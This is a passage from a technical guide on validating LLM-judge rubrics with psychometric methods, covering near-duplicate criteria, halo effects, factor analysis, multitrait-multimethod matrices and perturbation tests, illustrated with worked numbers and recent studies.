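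Yazdani and colleagues found that criteria with similar wording had redundant verdicts more often than expected by chance. Among the pairs with the most similar text, 18.5% had redundant verdicts, compared with 11.2% expected by chance. Among the least similar pairs, the observed and expected rates were both 3.7%.

Near-duplicates make a rubric look more precise than it is. At θ = 1, the criterion about warning signs has an information of 1.00. If the developer adds a copy of it, the calculated information rises to 2.00 and the standard error falls from 1.00 to 0.71, although the copy adds nothing. If the two verdicts correlate at 0.5 among equally good responses, the pair's actual information is 2 / (1 + 0.5) = 1.33. The copies can also raise each other's estimated discrimination because they agree closely. The greedy method doesn't prevent this, since its logarithm spreads the criteria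 over levels of quality without accounting for their meaning. Developers should merge near-duplicates before they fit the model.

Halo is harder to detect. Suppose the judge's general impression of a response shifts all its verdicts, and this impression is unrelated to quality and has half the variance of quality. The model can't separate the two, so it treats their sum as θ. The sum has a variance of 1.5, and rescaling it to 1 multiplies every discrimination by √1.5 and every criterion's peak information by 1.5, so the rubric appears 50% more informative. But even with unlimited criteria, the estimated θ would correlate at only 1/√1.5 = 0.82 with real quality. Q₃ would look normal because θ already includes the impression.

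A simulation by Yazdani and colleagues shows a related weakness. When they made the judge too lenient towards longer responses, in all 19 comparisons RRT's rewards were further from the correct rewards than the simple share of criteria met. RRT did better in all 19 when they instead put random errors into 30% of the criteria. The model can give less weight to an unreliable criterion, but it cannot detect a bias that affects all of a response's verdicts. Zhu's comparison with gold labels can also expose this kind of bias.

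## Finding how many qualities the criteria measure

Item response theory places every response on one quality scale, so a developer needs to check whether one quality can explain the verdicts. Factor analysis checks this by looking for a small number of unobserved factors that could produce the correlations among the criteria. It is most useful for reflective criteria. It can also reveal overlap in a formative checklist, although the criteria there don't have to share a factor.

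### From correlations to factors

Suppose a judge scores many responses on five criteria, and every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.6. If we rescale each criterion to a variance of 1, the total variance is 5.

An *eigenvalue* is the variance of a particular weighted sum of the criteria, with squared weights that add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance such a sum can have. In this example, equal weights of 1/√5 give the largest variance. The unweighted sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.6 = 17, where the 20 comes from counting each of the ten pairs twice. Multiplying each score by 1/√5 divides this variance by 5, so the first eigenvalue is 3.4, or 68% of the total variance of 5. The other four eigenvalues are 0.4 each.

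The *effective number of dimensions* summarises how evenly the variance is spread:

(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 5² / (3.4² + 4 × 0.4²) = 25 / 12.2 ≈ 2.0

Here λ stands for the eigenvalues. The result would be 5 if the criteria were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

The effective number measures how much the criteria overlap, and counting factors takes a different method. Even with an effective number of 2, one factor can produce all of these correlations if each criterion has a loading of √0.6 ≈ 0.77, since the correlation between two criteria is then the product of their loadings, 0.6. The factor explains 60% of each criterion's variance. The other 40% is error or specific to that criterion, and it also counts toward the effective number.

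### Choosing the number of factors

The popular Kaiser criterion keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but this keeps too many factors when a rubric has many criteria. With 24 unrelated criteria and 300 responses, about 11 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance.

*Parallel analysis* corrects for chance by comparing the real eigenvalues with those from data that have no factors:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real scores.
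2. Shuffle each criterion's scores separately. This keeps its pass rate but removes its relationship with the other criteria.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled scores, and repeat about 1,000 times.
4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled scores. Test the second factor against the second eigenvalues, and stop at the first factor that fails.

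With five criteria and 300 responses, shuffled scores have a first eigenvalue of about 1.2 and a second of about 1.1. The eigenvalues in the example above are 3.4 and 0.4, so parallel analysis keeps one factor.

When there are several factors, *rotation* makes them easier to interpret. Suppose two criteria about accuracy each have loadings of 0.6 and 0.4 on two factors, and two criteria about tone each have loadings of 0.6 and −0.4. The first factor looks like overall quality and the second like a contrast between accuracy and tone. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees gives the accuracy criteria loadings of 0.71 and 0.14, and the tone criteria loadings of 0.14 and 0.71. The factors now look like accuracy and tone. Both versions imply the same correlations, 0.52 within each pair and 0.20 between the pairs, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

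Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while promax lets them correlate. Promax is usually the better choice for judge rubrics, because accurate responses are often clear too.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and grouped responses

Yes-or-no verdicts can create factors that reflect how hard the criteria are to meet. Suppose four criteria measure the same quality without error, and 90% of responses meet the two easy ones while 50% meet the two hard ones. The two easy criteria have a correlation of 1 with each other, as do the two hard ones. But an easy and a hard criterion correlate at only 0.33, because 40% of responses meet the easy one and fail the hard one. The eigenvalues are 2.67, 1.33, 0 and 0, so the Kaiser criterion gives two factors even though the criteria measure only one quality.

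*Tetrachoric correlations* avoid this problem by assuming that a continuous, normally distributed quality underlies each verdict and estimating the correlation between those qualities. The estimates become unstable when a combination of verdicts is rare, so a safety criterion that nearly every response meets should be left out of the factor analysis, even if it stays in the rubric.

When the data include several responses from each model or to each prompt, the factors that explain differences between models can differ from those that explain differences between responses, as in the earlier example with accuracy and clarity. The developer should therefore subtract prompt averages if the rubric will compare responses to the same prompt, or analyse model averages if it will compare models. Parallel analysis also sets its thresholds as if all responses were independent, but 300 replies to 15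 questions provide less evidence than 300 independent replies would.

### Confirmatory analysis

The methods so far are exploratory, since they let every criterion load on every factor. In *confirmatory* factor analysis, the developer decides beforehand which criteria belong to which factor, sets the other loadings to zero and tests whether the model can reproduce the correlations between criteria. The test needs new responses, preferably to new prompts. If a developer splits the pilot data instead, all responses to a prompt should go into the same half.

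The chi-square statistic, χ², measures the mismatch between the model and the data, but it grows with the sample size. Most researchers therefore also report fit indices. Two common ones are

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

N is the number of responses, and df is the number of correlations minus the number of values estimated to explain them. The subscript 0 marks a model in which no criteria correlate. A third index, SRMR, is roughly the typical gap between a predicted and an observed correlation. A common rule of thumb is that a good model has an RMSEA of at most 0.06, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an SRMR of at most 0.08.

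### Five criteria for consulting reports

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, had former consultants score 210 reports by three AI research agents. The experts gave each report 0 to 3 points on five criteria. A senior consultant had reviewed the draft criteria to make sure they didn't overlap, but the scores overlapped anyway:

| | Data | Rigour | Focus | Execution | Format |
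|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Analytical rigour | 0.62 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Relevance and focus | 0.54 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1 |

The average correlation is 0.60. Asthana and colleagues infer that the rubric probably measures two or three factors and leave a formal factor analysis for later.

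The eigenvalues suggest only one factor. The first is 3.4, and the second is 0.67, which is well below what shuffled scores would give for the second. The effective number of dimensions is 2.0, the same as in the example where one factor explained everything.

The individual correlations point to two factors. If there were only one, each correlation would be the product of the two criteria's loadings on it. Multiplying the data–execution correlation by the focus–format correlation would then give the same result as multiplying data–focus by execution–format, since both products contain the same four loadings. Instead, the results are 0.74 × 0.66 = 0.49 and 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29.

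Data, rigour and execution seem to form one group, and focus and format another. The average correlation is 0.69 within the first group, 0.66 within the second and 0.54 between them. Dividing 0.54 by √(0.69 × 0.66) gives an estimated correlation of 0.81 between the two factors. Fitting both models to the published correlations gives approximately:

| Model | χ² | df | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
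| One factor | 49 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Two correlated factors | 16 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Two factors fit much better, though the RMSEA is still too high. Parallel analysis misses the second factor because it is closely related to the first and has only two criteria. The better fit is weak evidence for two factors, since the groups come from the same table that the models were fitted to, and the 210 reports answer only 70 prompts. Asthana and colleagues plan to roughly double the number of prompts, which would allow a proper test.

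Overlapping criteria can still matter for individual decisions. Asthana and colleagues accepted a report if it passed at least 80% of a set of task-specific checks, averaged at least 2.5 points and had no zeros. Twelve rejected reports passed enough checks and scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. The low score was for execution in five cases, data in four, format in three, and rigour or focus in none. Execution and data, the most highly correlated pair in the table, therefore account for nine of the 12 cases. Some of the 12 might have been rejected even without the low score, because 13 of the 42 reports that passed enough checks and had no score below 2 were also rejected.

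### Planned qualities that people could not separate

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) planned a set of factors for HUMAINE, their study of how people rate chatbots, but dropped it after the pilot. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, they report asking 514 Americans to do six everyday tasks with six different models. The participants rated each model on 30 questions about qualities such as usefulness, tone and transparency.

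Petrova and colleagues expected five factors: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. In the confirmatory analysis, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so this suggests that participants' ratings didn't distinguish between the two. Exploratory models with three and five factors also gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of a question's variance. The four-factor model was more stable, and four eigenvalues exceeded 1.

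The researchers settled on four groups of questions: task performance and reasoning, fluidity and adaptiveness, communication style, and trust and safety. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each group, but this doesn't show that the groups are distinct. The eight questions on task performance had an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.80. If all 30 questions measured a single quality and correlated this strongly, any eight of them would have the same alpha. The four groups also came from the ratings of the same 514 people, so a new sample might produce different groups.

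### Human and model reviewers of the same rubric

Scores from people and models can appear to have different factors even when both use the same rubric. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 16 criteria to review AI-generated feedback on computer science assignments. People scored 200 pieces of feedback, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on some of those scores reviewed 2,000 others. People's scores on several criteria were positively correlated, while most correlations among the model's scores were near zero. The Kaiser criterion gave four factors for people and six for the model.

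Qian, Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to halo in the human scores and a more mechanical use of the rubric by the model. There are other explanations:

- **Different feedback.** The model reviewed feedback from a different mix of AI tutors. By its scores, every tutor averaged between 91 and 99 out of 100 on content quality, and criteria that hardly vary can't have strong correlations with much else.
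- **Random errors.** On content quality, the model's agreement with human labels had a kappa of only 0.32. Random errors in its scores would make the correlations lower.
- **The Kaiser criterion.** The factor analysis seems to have used 15 of the 16 criteria. If 15 criteria were completely unrelated, about seven eigenvalues would exceed 1, so finding six is no evidence of six qualities.

The researchers reported five factors for both groups to make them comparable. To check the model's factors, they removed 20% of its scores and repeated the analysis. The loadings changed by only 0.012 on average, but a close match was likely because both analyses included the same 80% of the scores. Comparing human and model scores on the same feedback would be a better test of whether the reviewers differ.

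### Verdicts that the criteria do not explain

Factor analysis shows how the criteria relate to each other, but a judge's overall verdict may depend on something other than the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. A judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. A regression predicting the verdict from the five scores left about 55% of the variance in verdicts unexplained, on average.

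| Judge | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Part of the unexplained variance may come from judges following the prompt, which asked them to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question. The regression used the same weights for every question. Suppose correctness alone decides the verdict on half of the questions, and style alone decides it on the other half. If correctness and style are unrelated and vary equally, the regression explains only 50% of the variance, even though the criteria fully determine every verdict.

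Missing scores also weaken the result. When the software couldn't find a score in the judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened to between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's scores, depending on the set-up, but only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's, so missing scores can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 26%.

Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and concluded that the judges hardly distinguish between the criteria. However, the models in this comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M will probably lose on almost every criterion, which would raise the correlations. The rubric may add to the overlap, since judges read in it that short answers usually score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

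When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into one Elo rating per model, the share of variance explained by the criteria rose to 99.8%. They warn that this conversion hides the uncertainty in the individual verdicts. The result also shows how averaging over many questions can make noisy verdicts look orderly. With only about a dozen models in each set, five predictors can fit the ratings closely anyway.

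### Three explanations for one dominant factor

When one factor dominates, the qualities may actually be correlated, the judge may show a halo effect (its overall assessment of a response influences its score on each criterion), or the sample may mix strong and weak responses.

A few complete failures are enough to create a strong factor. Suppose two criteria are unrelated in 90% of responses, each with an average of 2 points and a variance of 0.5. The other 10% are empty files that score 0 on both. Across all responses, the correlation is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.45) = 0.44. Complete failures probably cause some of the correlation among the consulting criteria. Seven of the reports by OpenAI's agent received a zero, and each had zeros on all five criteria.

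Models also differ in overall strength when no judge is involved. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Standard benchmarks mostly use answer keys or automatic tests, so a judge's halo effect is an unlikely cause. A rubric pilot that covers many models of different strength is therefore likely to show a strong general factor, but that result is weak evidence about how responses from one model differ.

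Three tests can separate the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the correlations or scores.

| Test | Qualities go together | Judge has a halo | Sample mixes strong and weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove complete failures and subtract model and prompt averages | Correlations remain | Correlations remain | Correlations fall |
| Change one quality and keep the others the same | Only that score changes | Other scores change too | Only that score changes |
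| Use a different judge for each criterion | Correlations remain | Correlations fall, unless the judges share the halo | Correlations remain |

Changing one quality at a time gives the clearest evidence about the judge. The shop could take 50 chatbot replies and make four versions of each: correct and clear, correct and muddled, wrong and clear, and wrong and muddled. Accuracy and clarity are then unrelated by design. Suppose the judge gives these average scores for clarity on a 5-point scale:

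| | Clear wording | Muddled wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct return period | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Wrong return period | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Muddled wording lowers the clarity score by 2 points, as it should. Stating the wrong return period lowers it by 0.6 points although the wording is just as clear, so the judge shows a halo effect. Before drawing that conclusion, people should check that the edited replies are still clear, because a factual error can make a reply confusing if it contradicts another sentence.

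This experiment can't show whether accuracy and clarity are correlated in real replies. To find out, the shop needs human labels on unedited replies, ideally with different people labelling each quality so that a labeller's judgment of one doesn't influence their judgment of the other.

The judge should score one criterion per call in these tests. Sunkavalli's essay judges showed about half as much halo when each criterion had its own call. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of text and images, tested four leading models and found that scoring all criteria together generally made them less sensitive to trade-offs, cases where one response is better on one criterion and worse on another. Asking for a written explanation in each separate call may reduce accuracy. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, separate calls lowered the average score of twelve judges by 0.2 points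 without explanations and by 3.0 points with them.

### Merging, keeping or reweighting a criterion

A high correlation is a reason to reread two criteria, but it doesn't settle what to do with them.

The developer should merge two criteria if they require the same thing and their gold labels almost never differ. The developer should keep the clearer criterion or write a new one, because joining the two with "and" would put two requirements in one criterion. If the judge's verdicts agree but the gold labels don't, the problem is halo, and merging would hide it.

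Two correlated criteria are both worth keeping if a response can fail one of them alone and the failure matters. In the consulting rubric, data integrity and execution correlated at 0.74, but a report with accurate data and a serious calculation error is still unusable.

Correlated criteria need reweighting if they are all necessary but together count one quality too heavily. Suppose a rubric has four accuracy criteria that correlate at 0.6 and one tone criterion unrelated to them, all with a variance of 1. The accuracy criteria contribute 4 + 12 × 0.6 = 11.2 to the variance of the total score and tone contributes 1, so accuracy accounts for 92% of the variance. If the developer averages the accuracy criteria before adding tone, accuracy accounts for 41% and tone for 59%. The developer has to use the definition of the construct to choose the right balance, since factor analysis can't determine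 how much tone should matter.

### What total scores and subscores mean

The number of factors affects which scores a developer can report.

| Structure | Total score | Subscores |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Measures the shared quality | Mostly repeat the total with more error |
| Correlated factors | Useful as a broad summary if the definition covers all of them | Useful if the differences between them are reliable |
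| Unrelated factors | An index that depends on the chosen weights | More informative than the total |
| Formative checklist | An index, with separate requirements for critical criteria | Can follow the parts of the definition, whatever the correlations |

Whether differences between subscores are reliable depends on how closely the subscores correlate. If two subscores have the same variance, the reliability of the difference between them is

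(average reliability of the subscores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

In the consulting rubric, a content subscore (data, rigour and execution) would have an alpha of about 0.87, and a presentation subscore (focus and format) about 0.80. The two would correlate at about 0.67. Using the mean of the two alphas, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.83 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.49. About half of the variation in such differences is therefore noise, so a report's scoring slightly higher on content than on presentation means little.

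Subscores can be more useful for comparing models, since random errors in single responses average out. In HUMAINE's main study of 28 models, Grok 3 ranked second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on both communication style and fluidity, a difference that an overall score would hide. However, participants chose a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner, so rankings on trust and safety depend on far fewer clear preferences. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge trust and safety, and recommend testing them with more specialised scenarios.

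## Testing convergent and discriminant validity

Factor analysis can show that a judge's scores fall into groups, but the groups may come from the judge rather than the responses. To find out which, a developer has to measure the same qualities in a second way. Scores have *convergent validity* if they agree with other measures of the same quality, and *discriminant validity* if they are distinct from measures of different qualities. A judge needs both. If accurate responses also tend to be good in other ways, a judge that scores everything by overall impression will agree fairly well with people about accuracy without measuring accuracy itself.

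### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed testing both kinds of validity with one table of correlations. It needs at least two qualities, which they call traits, and at least two methods of measuring each. Suppose a judge and a group of people score the same 100 replies from the shop's chatbot for accuracy and clarity. These invented results show the correlations, with each score's reliability in brackets:

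| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity | People: accuracy | People: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accuracy | (0.90) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Judge: clarity | 0.75 | (0.90) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| People: accuracy | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.80) | 0.40 |
| People: clarity | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.60) |

Campbell and Fiske check four things:

1. Scores for the same quality from different methods should correlate well above zero. The judge and the people correlate at 0.60 on accuracy and 0.45 on clarity.
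2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different qualities from different methods. Both are above 0.35.
3. They should also be higher than the correlation between different qualities from the same method. People's scores pass, because 0.60 and 0.45 are above 0.40. The judge's scores fail, because they correlate with each other at 0.75.
4. The qualities should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method measures them. Two qualities have only one correlation per method, so this check needs at least a third quality, such as tone.

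The judge's clarity scores are therefore closer to its own accuracy scores than to people's clarity scores. The judge also separates the two qualities less than people do, whose scores for them correlate at only 0.40. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a fifth check, which compares the average correlation between qualities across methods. If it differs a lot from one method to another, at least one method is probably adding an effect of its own to the scores, which for a judge is likely to be halo.

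Measures often fail the third check. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

The correlation of 0.35 may arise because accurate replies really are clearer, or because the judge and the people share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies. A shared bias would raise all the correlations between the judge and the people, so the gap between 0.60 and 0.35 is better evidence of validity than 0.60 alone.

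A hundred replies are enough for some of these comparisons but not all. A standard test for comparing two correlations that share a score shows that chance would rarely produce the gap between 0.75 and 0.45. But the judge's clarity score correlates at 0.45 with people's clarity scores and at 0.35 with their accuracy scores, and chance could easily produce that gap. The shop would need about 370 replies to establish it.

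### Correcting for unreliability

Random errors lower correlations, so people and judge may agree poorly on clarity simply because the people's scores are noisy. The usual correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

For clarity, this gives 0.45 / √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.61.

| Correlation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
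| Accuracy, judge with people | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Clarity, judge with people | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with clarity, judge | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy with clarity, people | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Noise explains part of the difference between the judge and the people, but the judge still fails the third check. By the same formula, even an error-free measure of clarity would be expected to correlate with these people's scores at only √0.60 = 0.77.

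The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same people rate both qualities, the halo effect makes those errors correlate, and the corrected correlation of 0.58 is too high. The correction also accounts only for the kinds of error that the reliability estimate covers, so an estimate from repeated runs of the judge doesn't correct for the prompt's wording.

Correcting a correlation for unreliability is very imprecise when reliability is low. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models describe their own habits with how they behave. In the study, 151 people rated 300 of the models' responses to ordinary prompts. Self-reported verbosity correlated at 0.40 with these ratings, and because the ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, the correction raised the correlation to 0.71.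 But the 95% interval for the original correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Scaling both ends by the same amount gives about −0.3 to 1.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. This calculation also ignores the uncertainty in the reliability estimate.

Marsh and colleagues measure each combination of quality and method with several questions, fit a confirmatory factor model, and apply the checks to the correlations between the factors, so they don't have to correct correlations one at a time. This requires much more data, but it is easier than modelling separate factors for qualities and methods, which often fails to produce a usable solution. A developer with a few hundred labels can report both the observed and corrected correlations, but only the observed ones describe how the judge's scores will perform in use.

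### Why a second model is a weak second method

Replacing the people in the matrix with another language model would be much cheaper, but it would give only weak evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Two language models that read the same rubric are similar methods, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability.

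Suppose the true quality of the responses has a variance of 1. Each judge's errors also have a variance of 1, half of it from a bias that both judges share. The judges' scores then correlate at 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If their errors were independent, the scores would correlate at 0.50. In both cases, each judge correlates with true quality at 0.71, so the shared bias increases agreement between the judges without making either more accurate.

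*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that even quite different models make the same errors. The researchers tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. On seven sets of responses with mostly graded criteria, they took Jev's 84 most confident errors and looked at the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges. Those verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. With a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the median verdict of several judges was never clearly more accurate than using the best one. However, the researchers counted any departure from the human label as an error, so faulty labels could account for some of the agreement.

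Contreras tested whether judges' ratings and models' self-reports share something that human ratings lack. The evidence was clearest for responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with users. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, although judges' and human ratings correlated at 0.59.

If a single quality underlies all three measures, with loadings a for self-reports, b for judges and c for people, the three correlations are ab, bc and ac. Since b can't exceed 1, ac must be at least ab × bc, which is about 0.32. The observed correlation between self-reports and people is only 0.18, which suggests that the self-reports and the judges share a second influence. But the 95% interval for the observed value minus this minimum runs from −0.36 to 0.07, so with only 25 models a single quality is still possible.

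The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 had a p-value of 0.042, without correction for the other four qualities in the study. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link between self-reports and judges. The evidence for a shared bias is therefore suggestive. Still, a developer who had validated the self-reports only against judges would have found good support for them and had no reason to look further.

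### Experts, outcomes and automatic checks

The most direct alternative is to use experts, in the shop's case the staff who handle returns. They should score the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and different people should again score accuracy and clarity.

Outcomes are a more independent test because nobody has to apply a rubric to measure them. The shop could check whether customers who receive low-scoring replies are more likely to contact it again. Suppose 25% of the 200 customers with low-scoring replies do, compared with 12% of the 200 with high-scoring replies. The correlation between score and repeat contact has a magnitude of only 0.17, even though the repeat-contact rate is more than twice as high for low-scoring replies, so a modest correlation with an outcome can still matter.

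Hard questions could produce the same difference, since they may both lower scores and lead to more follow-up messages. The shop could compare customers who asked similar questions. Better still, it could generate a high-scoring and a low-scoring reply to each question and choose at random which to send, provided that neither could harm the customer. The choice of outcome also matters. The customer with the five-week-old headphones would probably be satisfied with the chatbot's wrong answer until the shop refused her return, so the shop would be more likely to detect the error from the decision at the returns desk than from a satisfaction survey straight after the chat.

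Deterministic checks use code instead of a judge, for example to compare the return period in a reply with the policy database, or to count words to test a score for concision. In Contreras's study, judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, and people's ratings at only 0.44. Contreras sees this gap as an example of judges' known length bias. However, dividing 0.44 by √0.31 to correct for noise in the human ratings gives 0.79, so most of the gap may come from that noise.

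Programs, too, can measure the wrong thing. Contreras also counted phrases that signal a refusal, as a check on ratings of how guarded a model is. The count correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings, so Contreras didn't use it.

### Changing one thing in the response

A developer can also alter a response in one known respect and see whether the verdict changes. The 50 replies from the earlier test for halo can be reused here. The accuracy verdict should change when the developer makes the return period in a clear reply wrong, but not when the developer only muddles the wording. Suppose the judge changes its verdict on 47 of the 50 replies with wrong return periods and keeps it on 46 of the 50 muddled versions. Its *sensitivity* is then 94% and its *invariance* is 92%.

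Both figures are necessary because a judge that always answers MET has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that answers at random still changes many of the verdicts it should. Tests of judges usually look for bias by making harmless edits, so they measure only invariance.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) measured convergent and discriminant validity with sentences that claim more than their evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim's scope, such as from one river basin to all basins, while others strengthened the claim, such as by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the format, register or clause order.

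Three annotators compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. The researchers kept 246 edits that at least two annotators recognised as making the claim too strong or too broad, and 96 harmless edits. They dropped two types of supposedly harmless edit, padding and added detail, because the annotators disagreed about whether these changed the claim.

Seven judges graded the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after harmless edits. On average, the verdicts changed after 5.5% of the harmless edits and only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%.

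| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring subject | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | 37.9% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge | 21.0% |
| Change of format (harmless) | 2.9% |

All seven judges detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength, by 12 percentage points on average. Differences in length don't seem to explain this gap. The people had an easier task because they saw both versions together, while the judges graded each sentence. A rubric for catching overstated claims should probably name hedges and conditions, and the developer can repeat the test to see whether that helps.

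In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the response or the conversation. On HealthBench criteria, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They argue that the wording of a rubric may influence verdicts regardless of the response.

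A perfect judge could be just as predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose 90% of responses meet each criterion in one half of the set, and 10% meet each criterion in the other half. Someone who knows only the criterion can then predict 90% of the correct verdicts. Predicting gold labels from the same text would show how much of the result comes from these differences in difficulty.

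Bagaria and colleagues acknowledged this explanation and tested the judge more directly with two altered versions of its input. In the first experiment, a model wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

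The second experiment reversed the criterion and kept the response the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. When the verdict didn't change, the judge usually marked the response as meeting neither version. That can be correct, because a response that doesn't mention an ambulance fails both "tells the user to call an ambulance" and "tells the user not to call an ambulance".

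The first experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a poor judge. It provides little evidence about current judges, because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, and another small model wrote the test responses.

These tests also depend on realistic edits. A judge that catches a return period changed from 30 days to 60 may still miss a subtler error in a real reply or accept text written to fool it.

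### Human labels that don't follow the rubric

If the judge and the people disagree, the people may be the ones departing from the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* looked for unwritten conventions behind the human labels, with these results:

| Criterion | What the rubric says | What the raters seem to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in essays by English learners | The top level means native-like facility | Compared the essays with those of other learners |
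| Chatbot's use of a supplied fact | The response uses the fact well | Accepted all 18 responses for which there was no fact |
| Factual accuracy of answers | The top level means entirely accurate | Gave the top level to an answer claiming that SD cards need no power supply |
| Correctness of chatbot replies | All relevant facts and no errors | Gave scores that correlated at 0.94 with overall helpfulness |

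On grammar, four judges scored the essays one to two levels below the human label on average. They matched the human label exactly 0.4 to 19.0% of the time, while one trained rater matched the other 50.4% of the time. The last row shows that human scores can also fail the third check in the matrix. A judge that separated correctness from helpfulness better than the raters in that row would agree with them less.

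The researchers inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test them experimentally. The second model of Jev's type also complicates the explanation for the essays, because with one way of asking for scores, it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time across all the criteria, about as often as the raters matched each other.

A developer who finds such a mismatch has to decide which standard is right. If it is the raters' convention, that convention belongs in the rubric, perhaps with sample essays at each level. If it is the written criterion, people should label the responses again.

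Human preferences may also follow features that have little to do with the construct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a simple predictor, using only surface features such as length and formatting, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. This doesn't prove that people voted for length, since longer answers may be better. But a judge that matches 70% of those votes is only slightly more accurate than the predictor, so its agreement with people is little evidence that it measures more than surface features. Developers should report the accuracy of such a predictor next to the judge's.

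### How much agreement is possible

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which was one criterion applied to one response. Because 77% of the verdicts were positive, two physicians would often agree by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of just under 0.4.

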